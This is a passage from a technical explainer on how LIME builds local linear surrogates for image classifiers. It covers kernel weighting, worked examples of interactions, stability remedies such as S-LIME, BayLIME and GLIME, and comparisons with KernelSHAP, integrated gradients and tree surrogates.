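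When there are many regions, the weights do little to keep the fit local. With 60 regions, about 95% of random masks hide between 23 and 37 of them, and the weights of these masks only range from 0.69 down to 0.31. The chance that a mask hides fewer than ten regions is about 1 in 65 million. The regression almost never includes an image that closely resembles the photograph, apart from the original, which the software uses as its first example.

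The 2016 paper describes a different procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues first drew the number of visible regions at random, with every number equally likely, and then chose which regions to show. With 60 regions, about one mask in six would hide fewer than ten. They also measured the distance between images using straight-line (L2) distance instead of cosine distance.

### The regression

The default fit chooses the intercept w₀ and the coefficients w_j that minimise

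Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ )² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the weighted squared error over the perturbed images xᵢ. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and prevents extreme values when the masks barely determine them. The software sets λ to 1. With 1,000 masks and 60 regions, this makes each coefficient only about 1% smaller.

Ridge regression rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero, so the default surrogate usually has a non-zero coefficient for every region, and the software displays the five regions with the largest positive ones. Ribeiro and colleagues instead wanted to limit the surrogate itself to at most K non-zero coefficients, and set K to 10 for the guitar photograph. There are about 75 billion ways to pick 10 regions out of 60, so trying them all is impractical. Their approximation, K-Lasso, starts with Lasso regression, which penalises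 the absolute values of the coefficients rather than their squares. Under a heavy Lasso penalty all the coefficients are zero, and as the penalty falls they become non-zero one after another. K-Lasso uses this sequence to select K regions, then refits the model on them by least squares without a penalty. The current software still offers Lasso selection as an option.

This affects how to read the R² that the software reports. With K-Lasso, R² measures the fit of a model that uses only the ten regions in the explanation. With the default settings, it measures the fit of a model that uses all the regions, but the user sees only five of them, so a high R² doesn't show that the highlighted regions account for the output. A low R² is a warning in both cases. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applied LIME to networks trained on judgements of image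 authenticity. It measured the fit for every image and took it into account when interpreting the maps, on the grounds that the coefficients of a surrogate that approximates the network poorly can't be treated as explanations.

Other implementations use quite different settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same software, defaults to 5,000 masks and a kernel width of 25. With cosine distance, which never exceeds 1 here, that width gives every mask a weight of at least 0.999, so the weighting has almost no effect. Xplique defaults to 150 masks, Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2.

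For their scanned documents, Telnoff and colleagues used Euclidean distance with a width of 1 and no penalty, and varied the number of masks from 100 to 8,000. Their formula gives a mask that hides 25 regions a weight of only 0.007. Without a penalty, such small weights are harmless because only the ratios between them matter, but LIME's usual penalty would shrink the coefficients a great deal. Results reported for "LIME" in two papers can therefore come from rather different models.

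### An example with three regions

Suppose a photograph of a wolf has three regions (the snow, the wolf's head and its body) and the classifier's probability for "wolf" follows this invented rule:

f = 0.1 + 0.6 × snow + 0.2 × snow × head

Each region's name equals 1 when the region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The head matters only if the snow is visible, and the body never matters. The three regions give eight possible masks, and the table shows the surrogate's prediction for each, first when fitted with equal weights and then with LIME's weights. Both fits leave out the small ridge penalty.

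| Snow | Head | Body | True f | LIME's weight | Prediction, equal weights | Prediction, LIME's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.884 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.730 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.728 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.128 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.024 |
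| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | −0.025 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is the average of f with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. This gives 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for the snow, 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 for the head, and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for the body. The overall average is 0.45, so the intercept is 0.45 − (0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.05. Every prediction is off by 0.05, so the squared errors add up to 0.02. The total variation is 1.02, so R² is 1 − 0.02/1.02 ≈ 0.98.

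Even with such a high R², the surrogate gives 0.85 for the original photograph, while the classifier gives 0.90. The regression doesn't force the surrogate to match the classifier on the image it is meant to explain.

With LIME's weights, the coefficients become 0.754 for the snow, 0.154 for the head and 0.002 for the body, with an intercept of −0.025. The prediction for the original image improves to 0.884, but when only the body is visible, the error grows from 0.05 to 0.124 and the surrogate predicts a negative probability. The body's coefficient is also slightly above zero, although the classifier ignores the body.

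A short explanation can leave out a region that the classifier uses. In this example, if K-Lasso keeps only one region, the equal-weight surrogate becomes 0.10 + 0.70 × snow. R² falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, but the explanation no longer shows that the classifier also uses the wolf.

### How an interaction is split

The term 0.2 × snow × head is an interaction, because the effect of one region depends on the other. With equal weights, a linear surrogate's best approximation of snow × head is

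½ snow + ½ head − ¼

The 0.2 therefore adds 0.1 to each coefficient and subtracts 0.05 from the intercept, so the snow's coefficient is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The coefficients alone do not show that part of this 0.7 depends on the head.

LIME gives more weight to masks that leave most of the picture visible. In those masks, the partner region is usually visible, so each region's coefficient includes 0.77 of the interaction instead of half. If the kernel were much narrower, only masks that hide a single region would matter, and each coefficient would include the whole interaction. The coefficients would then be 0.8 for the snow and 0.2 for the head, which is how far the probability falls when only that region is hidden. They add up to 1.0, although hiding everything lowers the probability by only 0.8, because both coefficients include the same interaction.

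With only three regions, the weights matter more than usual. With 60 regions and the same kernel width, each of the two regions would get about 0.51 of the interaction, so equal weights approximate LIME's defaults well for ordinary photographs. Consistent with this, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) calculated measures of how strongly the coefficients can respond to changes in the classifier's outputs, and found similar values for LIME's regression at the default width and for an equal-weight regression.

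### What the coefficients average

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, as the number of masks grows, the coefficients without the ridge penalty settle at fixed values:

w_j = (1/c) × ( σ₁ E[πf] + σ₂ E[πz_j f] + σ₃ Σ E[πz_k f] )

E stands for the average over all random masks, and the last sum runs over every region k other than j. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width, so they are the same for every classifier. As the kernel gets wider, the weights π approach 1 and the four constants approach 1/4, −1/2, 1 and 0. Each region is visible in half of the masks, so E[z_j f] is half the average output with region j shown. Putting these values into the formula gives

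w_j = 2 × ( E[f | region j shown] − E[f] )

For the snow, this is 2 × (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.70, as before.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that equal-weight least squares produces the Banzhaf value, a quantity from game theory that can measure a voter's power. For an image, region j's value is the change in the output when that region goes from hidden to shown, averaged over every combination of the other regions. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses this connection to estimate Banzhaf values by running a regression on a sample of masks, much as LIME does.

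A coefficient is an average, so it may describe a change that never happens. Showing the wolf's head raises the probability by 0.2 when the snow is visible and by nothing when the snow is hidden, but the coefficient is 0.1, which is wrong in both cases.

It also can't distinguish regions that need each other from regions that can replace each other. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 only when regions A and B are both visible, and another outputs 1 when at least one of them is. The equal-weight surrogates are

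both needed: ½A + ½B − ¼

either is enough: ½A + ½B + ¼

The two surrogates highlight the same regions with the same coefficients, and both have an R² of 0.67. Only the intercept differs, and the usual picture doesn't show it. For the original image, the surrogates predict 0.75 and 1.25, although both classifiers output 1. The software returns the intercept and this prediction, so a user can compare the prediction with the classifier's output. If the prediction is much too high, several regions probably contain the same evidence.

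*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) reports this kind of overlap in a photograph of a husky, which an Inception v3 network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 0.83. LIME gave the two most important regions, which were adjacent, coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible and the rest filled with average colours, the probability was 0.77. Showing the second as well raised it to 0.81, so the coefficient of 0.3 overstates what the second region adds to the first by a factor of more than seven.

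The outlines that average colours leave behind likely contributed some of the remaining probability. When Sokol and Flach showed the first region alone on a black background, the top answer changed to "Siberian husky", with a probability of 0.59.

Interactions between more than two regions lose even more. The shape detector from the previous section is an interaction between all p regions that the shape crosses, so with a wide kernel each region's coefficient is about 1/2^(p−1). These coefficients add up to p/2^(p−1), which is 1 for one or two regions, 0.75 for three and 0.31 for five. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that it doesn't matter how much of the shape a region contains, so if a single pixel of the shape spills into a second region, the first region's coefficient halves.

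Another popular method, KernelSHAP, avoids this loss by changing the weights. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat it as a special case of the same regression, with no penalty and with the weights

π = (d − 1) / ( C(d,k) × k × (d − k) )

C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of d. The denominator is zero when everything is visible or everything is hidden, so these two images get infinite weight, and the surrogate must match the classifier on both. The resulting coefficients are Shapley values, another quantity from game theory. They always add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs on the original image and on the image with everything hidden. For the wolf, KernelSHAP gives 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × head, which is exactly 0.9 for the original. When a shape crosses five regions, KernelSHAP gives each region a coefficient of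 1/5, compared with about 1/16 in LIME.

KernelSHAP still splits interactions without showing that it has, and the head's 0.1 is still an average of 0.2 and 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that every such method defines importance through its own assumptions, and that a study should report them along with the heatmap.

### One surrogate for each category

A linear surrogate outputs one number, so LIME fits a separate surrogate for each category it explains, by default the five with the highest probabilities. This takes little extra computation, because the classifier returns all its probabilities at once and LIME can use the same masks and queries for every category.

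Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that the coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of the models' coefficients, so if a classifier averages the outputs of two networks, its coefficients are the averages of theirs. Coefficients can also be added across categories. ImageNet has separate categories for many breeds of dog, so a user who wants to know why a network predicted a dog of any breed can add up a region's coefficients for all the breeds. This requires using the same masks for every category and skipping Lasso selection, because Lasso could keep different regions for different breeds.

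Since the probabilities add up to 1, a region's coefficients add up to 0 across all categories. If the invented classifier chose only between "wolf" and "husky", the equal-weight surrogate for "husky" would be 0.95 − 0.70 × snow − 0.10 × head. A region can therefore get a positive coefficient for "wolf" just because it lowers the probability of "husky".

Sokol and Flach criticise the separate fits because the user has to work out how they relate. The same region may be important for two categories to different degrees, and neither explanation shows what distinguishes the categories. They add that when a classifier is overconfident and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, the surrogate for any category but the top one may be very sensitive to which masks LIME sampled.

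### Probabilities, logits and log-odds

Before a network produces the probabilities that LIME fits, it computes an unrestricted score a_c for each category, called a logit. It then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(a_c) / Σ exp(a_k)

The probability scale compresses differences in evidence near 0 and 1. In Delaunay's example, hiding one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. A linear surrogate fitted to the probability will give that cue a small coefficient, even though hiding it makes the evidence much weaker.

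Fitting the logits would avoid the compression, but many classifiers only return probabilities. Logits also have no fixed zero, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If showing a patch of sky raises every logit by 5, the sky gets a coefficient of 5 in the surrogate for the "wolf" logit, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. For a similar reason, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) warns that a logit may respond positively to several categories at once, and describes explaining the log-odds instead.

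Log-odds compare one category with all the others together, so an amount added to every logit cancels out. They can also be calculated from the probability alone. In the wolf example, an equal-weight fit to the log-odds gives the snow a coefficient of 3.72 and the head 0.67, so the snow is 5.5 times as important as the head, instead of 7 times. Neither ratio is more correct, because they measure effects on different quantities.

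Delaunay compared log-odds with probabilities on text classifiers, using KernelSHAP. Log-odds brought no consistent benefit on natural text. On artificial rules with known trigger words, log-odds were better at revealing that either of two words was enough when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but worse at revealing that both words were needed. One reason is that a probability near 0 becomes a large negative number, so texts with almost everything removed can dominate the fit. To limit this, Delaunay raised any probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001.

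On one set of yes-or-no questions, the surrogate typically missed most of the variation, whether it was fitted to probabilities (median R² of 0.028) or log-odds (median R² of 0.333). The two scores can't be compared directly because the targets are different.

For image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explanations of logits and of probabilities become more alike as the number of categories grows. The methods it discusses use gradients or activations inside the network, so the result may not apply to LIME. Log-odds seem most worth trying when the classifier is almost certain and all the coefficients for the probability are small.

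### Linear classifiers and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out what LIME does when the classifier itself is linear, so that its output is the sum of each pixel value x_u times a fixed number λ_u. The coefficient of region j is then

w_j = Σ λ_u × (x_u − r_u)

The sum runs over the pixels in the region, and r_u is the value that replaces pixel u. The kernel width makes no difference here, because there are no interactions to split.

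The coefficient depends heavily, however, on what replaces the region's pixels. Suppose a region has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.4, which a linear classifier multiplies by 0.5 and 0.2. Replacing them with black (0) gives a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Replacing them with their average of 0.6, as LIME does by default, gives 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the classifier multiplied both pixels by the same number, and so responded only to the region's overall brightness, the default coefficient would be exactly 0, however large that number was and however much contrast the region had.

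A coefficient can also describe the classifier accurately and still mislead someone about the category. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give importance to suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label by themselves but help the model correct another feature. For example, a classifier might identify an animal by the brightness of its fur and subtract the brightness of a nearby wall to allow for the lighting. The wall gets a non-zero coefficient because the classifier uses it, but it isn't evidence for any animal. Someone looking for shortcuts could easily mistake this correction for one.

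Deep networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui used the formula to connect LIME with integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the network's internals. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. At the original image, it can be close to zero just because the network's confidence is already very high. Integrated gradients therefore fades the whole image into its replacement, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Adding up the results within a region gives the formula above, with the average gradient in place of λ_u. The two methods agree exactly for a linear classifier.

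The researchers tested how far this holds for real networks by comparing the regions that each method ranked highest. They used 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, and 1,000 larger ones from an ImageNet competition. They measured overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, as in the malaria test, but counted regions instead of area.

| Network | Photographs | Layers | Overlap, top 5 | Overlap, top 10 |
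|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For InceptionV3, an overlap of 0.35 means the two lists typically shared two or three of their five regions. This is well above chance, since a random list of five from about 60 regions would score about 0.05. Where the lists differed, the regions were often close together in the picture. But the near-perfect agreement came from a network that classified only 35% of its images correctly, and agreement was much lower for the networks that people actually use.

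The sizes of the coefficients also differed considerably even where the rankings were similar. Integrated gradients needed only 20 steps per image, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries, so it can be much faster when the gradients are available. But it doesn't work for every classifier. The output of a random forest, for example, changes only in sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients then gives every region zero, while LIME can still find regions that matter.

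## How stable the explanations are and how closely they match the network

Each run of LIME draws its own random masks, so two runs on the same image can highlight different regions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, give the example of a photograph that an Inception network labelled "Bernese mountain dog". Processing 100 masks took about 20 seconds on their computer, and three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations.

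Even with 1,000 perturbed samples per run, LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times with that many samples on one prediction from a table of breast cancer data, with five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order still changed from run to run.

### Why the coefficients vary

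The classifier always gives the same output for the same picture. The coefficients vary because the linear model does not fit those outputs exactly. If 60 regions each made a separate, fixed contribution to the output, 61 suitable masks would determine all the coefficients, and without the ridge penalty every run would agree. When the fit has errors, each new set of masks brings different errors, which push the coefficients in different directions. With equal weights, the standard deviation of a coefficient between runs is about

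2s / √n

Here s is the typical error of the surrogate on a perturbed image and n is the number of masks. Suppose s is 0.1 and two regions would have LIME coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 with unlimited masks. About 36% of runs put the two in the wrong order with 100 masks, compared with 13% with 1,000 masks and about 1 run in 5,000 with 10,000 masks. Regions with nearly equal coefficients can therefore need many more masks for a stable ranking than regions whose coefficients differ clearly. Using fewer regions also improves stability, as it did for the scanned documents, but the evidence on whether inpainting helps is mixed.

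Garreau and Mardaoui, who proved that the coefficients settle eventually, also calculated a number of masks that is sufficient. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, and leaving out the ridge penalty, the whole list of coefficients lies within a distance ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if

n ≥ 2²¹ × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

For 60 regions, the default kernel width of 0.25, a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formula requires about 3 × 10⁴⁹ masks, although only about 10¹⁸ different masks exist. The theorem's number is guaranteed to be enough for any classifier, so a real one may need far fewer. Garreau and Mardaoui call the guarantee "quite poor" for many regions or a narrow kernel, and 1,000 masks were enough in their test on a handwritten digit.

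### What counts as near the image

LIME is supposed to describe the classifier near one image, but its random masks almost never leave the picture nearly intact. With 60 regions, the chance that a mask hides six or fewer is

(1 + 60 + 1,770 + 34,220 + 487,635 + 5,461,512 + 50,063,860) / 2⁶⁰

or about 5 in 100 billion. At 1,000 masks per run, roughly one run in 20 million would include such a mask. Even then, its weight would be 0.98, only about twice the 0.50 of a typical mask, which hides half the regions. "Local" here therefore means that all the pictures are altered versions of the same photograph, not that they look much like it.

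Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed that LIME can miss the local decision boundary when its samples are spread too widely. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then used LIME to explain its decisions at three different places. The true boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but the three straight lines LIME fitted had similar slopes. Features that mattered across the whole dataset had outweighed those that mattered locally.

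They compared two remedies. The first used a narrower kernel. The second found the closest point that the classifier put in the other class and sampled only around it, so that the surrogate learned the nearest part of the boundary. They scored each surrogate on how well it separated the classifier's two classes within a small neighbourhood of the example. On credit data, the average score was 0.67 for standard LIME, 0.70 with the narrower kernel and 0.85 with sampling at the boundary. On news data, the scores were 0.64, 0.67 and 0.79.

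These were tables of numbers, where a value can change by any amount. A mask can only show or hide a region, so the closest possible neighbours of a photograph have one region hidden. The boundary idea could still apply to images, for example by searching for masks that only just change the label, but this would show what would change the network's decision rather than what its probability depends on.

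Simply narrowing LIME's kernel doesn't work well for images. At a width of 0.05, a mask that hides half the regions would have a weight of about 0.00000004, so the regression would depend almost entirely on the original image and the few masks that hide the least. This makes the coefficients less stable. Zhao and colleagues note that there is no effective way to find the best width, and that people usually try several and see whether the explanations make sense. This is risky when checking a classifier, because the explanation that makes the most sense may not show the shortcut the classifier uses.

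### Adding samples until the ranking settles

S-LIME decides during the run whether it has enough samples. It uses Lasso selection, in which each new feature is the one most strongly correlated with the errors that remain. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME compares it with the runner-up. If their correlations are c₁ and c₂, the leader must satisfy

c₁ − c₂ > Z × √(2s² / n)

In this formula, s² is the variance of the difference between the two features' contributions across the samples, and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The formula includes the 2 because the test checks whether the same feature would lead in a fresh run, and both runs contain sampling error. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples a lead of that size would need to pass the test, and starts again with that many. A lead half the required size needs four times as many samples, so 1,000 becomes 4,000.

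Two equally important features would never pass S-LIME's test, so the user has to set a maximum number of samples. The test also applies only to Lasso selection, not to the ridge regression that LIME uses by default for images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) add in *GLIME* that S-LIME needs much more computing time to achieve its stability.

### Starting from prior knowledge

BayLIME is meant for cases where more masks would take too long. It combines the new samples with an earlier estimate of the coefficients, which might come from explanations of similar images, another explanation method, or tests of the network. In the simplest case, with one region and equal weights w, the result is

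coefficient = [ λ × prior + (αwn/2) × new estimate ] / (λ + αwn/2)

λ is the number of observations the prior is worth, and α is the precision of the new ones. The 2 appears because the region is visible in half of the n masks. Suppose the prior is 0.3, λ and n are both 100, and α and w are both 1. The prior then gets two thirds of the weight. If two runs produce new estimates of 0.6 and 0.3, BayLIME returns 0.4 and 0.3, so the gap between the runs shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

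Zhao and colleagues report more consistent explanations than LIME and less sensitivity to the kernel width, since the prior depends on neither the masks nor the kernel. They also report higher fidelity, but this requires a prior with accurate information about the network. A wrong prior also makes the runs agree, and with a large enough λ the explanation would hardly depend on the network.

### Sampling nearby instead of weighting

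Ordinary ridge regression amounts to BayLIME with a prior of zero for every coefficient. If the masks have very small weights, this prior pulls the coefficients almost to zero. If the mask weights sum to W, LIME's default penalty shrinks each coefficient to roughly W/(W + 4) of its unpenalized size. With 1,000 masks weighing 0.50 each, W is 500, which gives the loss of about 1% mentioned earlier. If W were 0.001, the coefficients would keep only about 0.025% of their size.

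Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability mainly to the very small weights it gives masked images. In their formula, at a width of 0.25, a mask that hides h regions has a weight of e^(−16h), which is about 10⁻⁷ for one hidden region and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for 10 out of 20. With weights this small, the penalty pushes all the coefficients close to zero, so tiny differences between runs decide their ranking.

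One test ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each, keeping the regions fixed so that only the masks changed. The top 20 regions from two runs had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. R² was close to zero. Giving all masks equal weight made the rankings more stable, but removing the penalty helped only a little.

However, these tests used straight-line (L2) distance. With LIME's default cosine distance, the penalty barely matters. The results are a reason to be careful about combining L2 distance with a width of 0.25 and the usual penalty, but they don't show that LIME's current defaults fail in this way.

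GLIME removes the weights and samples directly from the desired neighbourhood. One version, GLIME-Binomial, hides each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), where σ is the width. It has the same limit as LIME with the corresponding weights. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image, so it needs no replacement colour. The table gives the average overlap of the top 20 regions between runs and the probability of hiding a region, calculated from the formula.

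| Width σ | Chance of hiding a region | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The best score, 0.998, is suspicious. If the software followed the published formula, more than 99% of runs with 60 regions and 1,024 samples would consist entirely of copies of the original photograph. Nothing could be learned from such runs, and the ranking would be the same arbitrary order each time.

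The other rows are more informative. At a width of 5, GLIME-Binomial hides about half the regions and weights all samples equally, which is close to what LIME does by default. The overlap at this width is 0.661, which means two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions. At a width of 0.5, it hides about one region in 60, and the overlap rises to 0.772. So sampling close to the image can make the ranking more stable, but the improvement is much smaller than the comparison with LIME under L2 distance suggests.

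GLIME-Gauss is even more stable, but it measures how the network reacts to noise in the pixels rather than to the removal of a region. Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate how well the explanations helped them understand wrong predictions. GLIME averaged 3.42 out of 5 and LIME 2.33. If LIME had the same L2 settings in this test, a low rating would be expected.

### What a low R² means

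More masks make an explanation more repeatable, but they can't help a linear model reproduce nonlinear behaviour. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026) gives an example using California house prices. The linear surrogate's coefficients were almost identical in every run, with an average similarity of 0.999, but its R² was only 0.297.

When R² is low, the coefficients are a bad guide to how far the probability would change if someone hid a particular set of regions. It doesn't follow that LIME has highlighted the wrong regions. Take the earlier shape detector, which needs all p regions of the shape to be visible. With equal weights and unlimited masks, the surrogate's R² is

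p / (2^p − 1)

R² is 0.67 for two regions, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five. Yet the five regions rank above all the others, whose coefficients are exactly zero. So when R² is low, it makes sense to test the ranking on the classifier itself, for example with the deletion score, before rejecting it.

A high R² can mislead too, particularly with few masks. LIME's software calculates R² on the same masks it used for the fit. If the outputs were noise, an unpenalised regression with 60 regions would still reach an average R² of about 0.61 with 100 masks, and 0.06 with 1,000. Calculating R² on fresh masks avoids this problem.

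### Trees as surrogates

A decision tree can represent interactions that a linear model can only average over. In the earlier wolf example, the head mattered only when the snow was visible. A tree first checks for the snow and outputs 0.1 if it is hidden. If the snow is visible, the tree checks the head and outputs 0.9 or 0.7. These three outputs match the invented classifier exactly. A tree can also distinguish a classifier that needs both of two regions from one that needs either of them, which LIME's coefficients cannot do.

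LIMEtree, by Sokol and Flach, fits one shallow tree to several categories. Each leaf, or endpoint, lists a probability for each category. A user can compare two leaves to see which image regions would have to be hidden or shown to get a different label. The explanations for "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" come from the same tree, so the user doesn't have to reconcile two models.

Sokol and Flach say that the tree can match the network perfectly under certain conditions. A tree with a separate leaf for every mask would do so, but their husky photograph had 11 regions. That tree would need 2,048 leaves, far too many to read. Trees are also inefficient when the regions' contributions simply add up. If ten regions each add 0.05 to the probability, a linear model needs ten coefficients and an intercept, while an exact tree needs 1,024 leaves.

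*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* tries to make trees more flexible. The method trains an ordinary tree on the perturbed samples, converts it into a small neural network with gradual thresholds instead of sharp ones, and then adjusts the whole network to fit the classifier better. The paper compared this neural tree with a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight datasets, three of which are shown in the table. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the explanations from repeated runs.

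| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, tree | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was Ames Housing, where the classifier was probably close to linear around most examples. On Digits, the higher R² came with much less stable explanations. The paper suggests that this variation between runs may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but someone who runs the method once can't tell whether they have found it.

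All eight datasets were tables of numbers, so it is unclear how much neural trees would help with photographs. Gradual thresholds are useful when a feature can take many values, but a region in a mask is either visible or hidden, so it has no intermediate values to smooth.

### Similar predictions, different explanations

Different networks can make similar predictions and still get different explanations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026) examined this using 1,367 AI-generated images, which 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked, and six networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and a network trained without labels using Barlow Twins. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a small model on top of it to predict the average human rating. They repeated the training ten times per network, with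 different random starting points and divisions of the images.

On images outside the training set, the average correlation between predicted and human ratings ranged from 0.50 for EfficientNetB3 to 0.63 for DenseNet161. Because the raters partly disagreed with one another, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.82.

For LIME, the researchers divided each image into up to 150 SLIC regions and used 1,200 masks, keeping each region visible with probability 0.7. The average R² ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 depending on the network, and values for individual images ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Across the ten versions of the same network, the LIME maps had average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. The maps agreed less on the most important areas, where the top 5% had an overlap of only 0.39 to 0.52. Agreement was easier to achieve because all ten versions shared the same unchanged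 network and differed only in the small model on top.

LIME maps from different networks agreed only weakly. Those from the two VGG networks, which have very similar designs, agreed the most. Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients inside the network, agreed moderately. Maps made by directly covering small squares of the image had average correlations near zero, except between the two VGGs.

The explanations could still be right, since the networks may have used different parts of the images. But with R² values around 0.5, some of the disagreement could also come from the surrogates. Disagreement between networks is not in itself a problem for someone checking one particular classifier, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to use such maps to learn what made the images look authentic to people, which was the study's main concern.

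The VGG networks also show that a closer-fitting surrogate doesn't imply a better network. Their surrogates had the highest R² values, 0.60 and 0.56. But the VGG networks had mostly learned to predict image quality, and people's ratings of quality correlated strongly with their ratings of authenticity (0.84). After the researchers controlled for quality, the correlation between the VGG predictions and the authenticity ratings was close to zero, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks.

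Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. LIME surrogates fitted this combined model fairly well, with R² values of about 0.6 to 0.7. But their maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps made by covering small squares of the image, a method that took several hours per image. The researchers concluded that LIME was not a viable substitute for the slower method in this case.

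## One simple model for the whole classifier

LIME's coefficients apply to only one photograph, because region 7 may be sky in one picture and a dog's ear in another. A global surrogate uses one set of coefficients for all images, so its inputs must mean the same thing in every picture. Choosing such inputs is the main difficulty.

### Training and testing the surrogate

Course slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) list the steps for building a simple model of the whole classifier. The developer collects images, which can be the network's training images or new ones of the same kind, and records the network's output for each. The developer then chooses a type of simple model, fits it to the recorded outputs, and measures how well it reproduces them before interpreting its coefficients.

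The images need no labels, so more of them cost only computing time. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, cropped, mirrored and recoloured small photographs at random, ran the altered copies through 16 deep networks, and saved the average logits. They then trained smaller networks to minimise

L = (1/T) Σ ‖ g(x) − a(x) ‖²

Here T is the number of images, a(x) is the list of saved logits for image x, and g(x) is the imitator's list. They used logits because probabilities compress what the networks learned about unlikely categories.

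A flexible surrogate can memorise the outputs it was fitted to, so the developer should measure its agreement with the classifier on other images. Altered copies of one photograph must not appear in both the fitting and test sets, or the test will contain near-duplicates of the fitted images.

The choice of images also limits what we can learn from the coefficients. LIME can hide the snow and keep the wolf, but a global surrogate is usually fitted to unaltered images. Suppose every wolf in the collection stands in snow and no other picture contains snow. The surrogates 0.1 + 0.8 × snow, 0.1 + 0.8 × wolf and 0.1 + 0.4 × snow + 0.4 × wolf then fit equally well, although they describe very different classifiers. We can only tell them apart with pictures of wolves without snow, or of snow without wolves.

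### Agreement and accuracy

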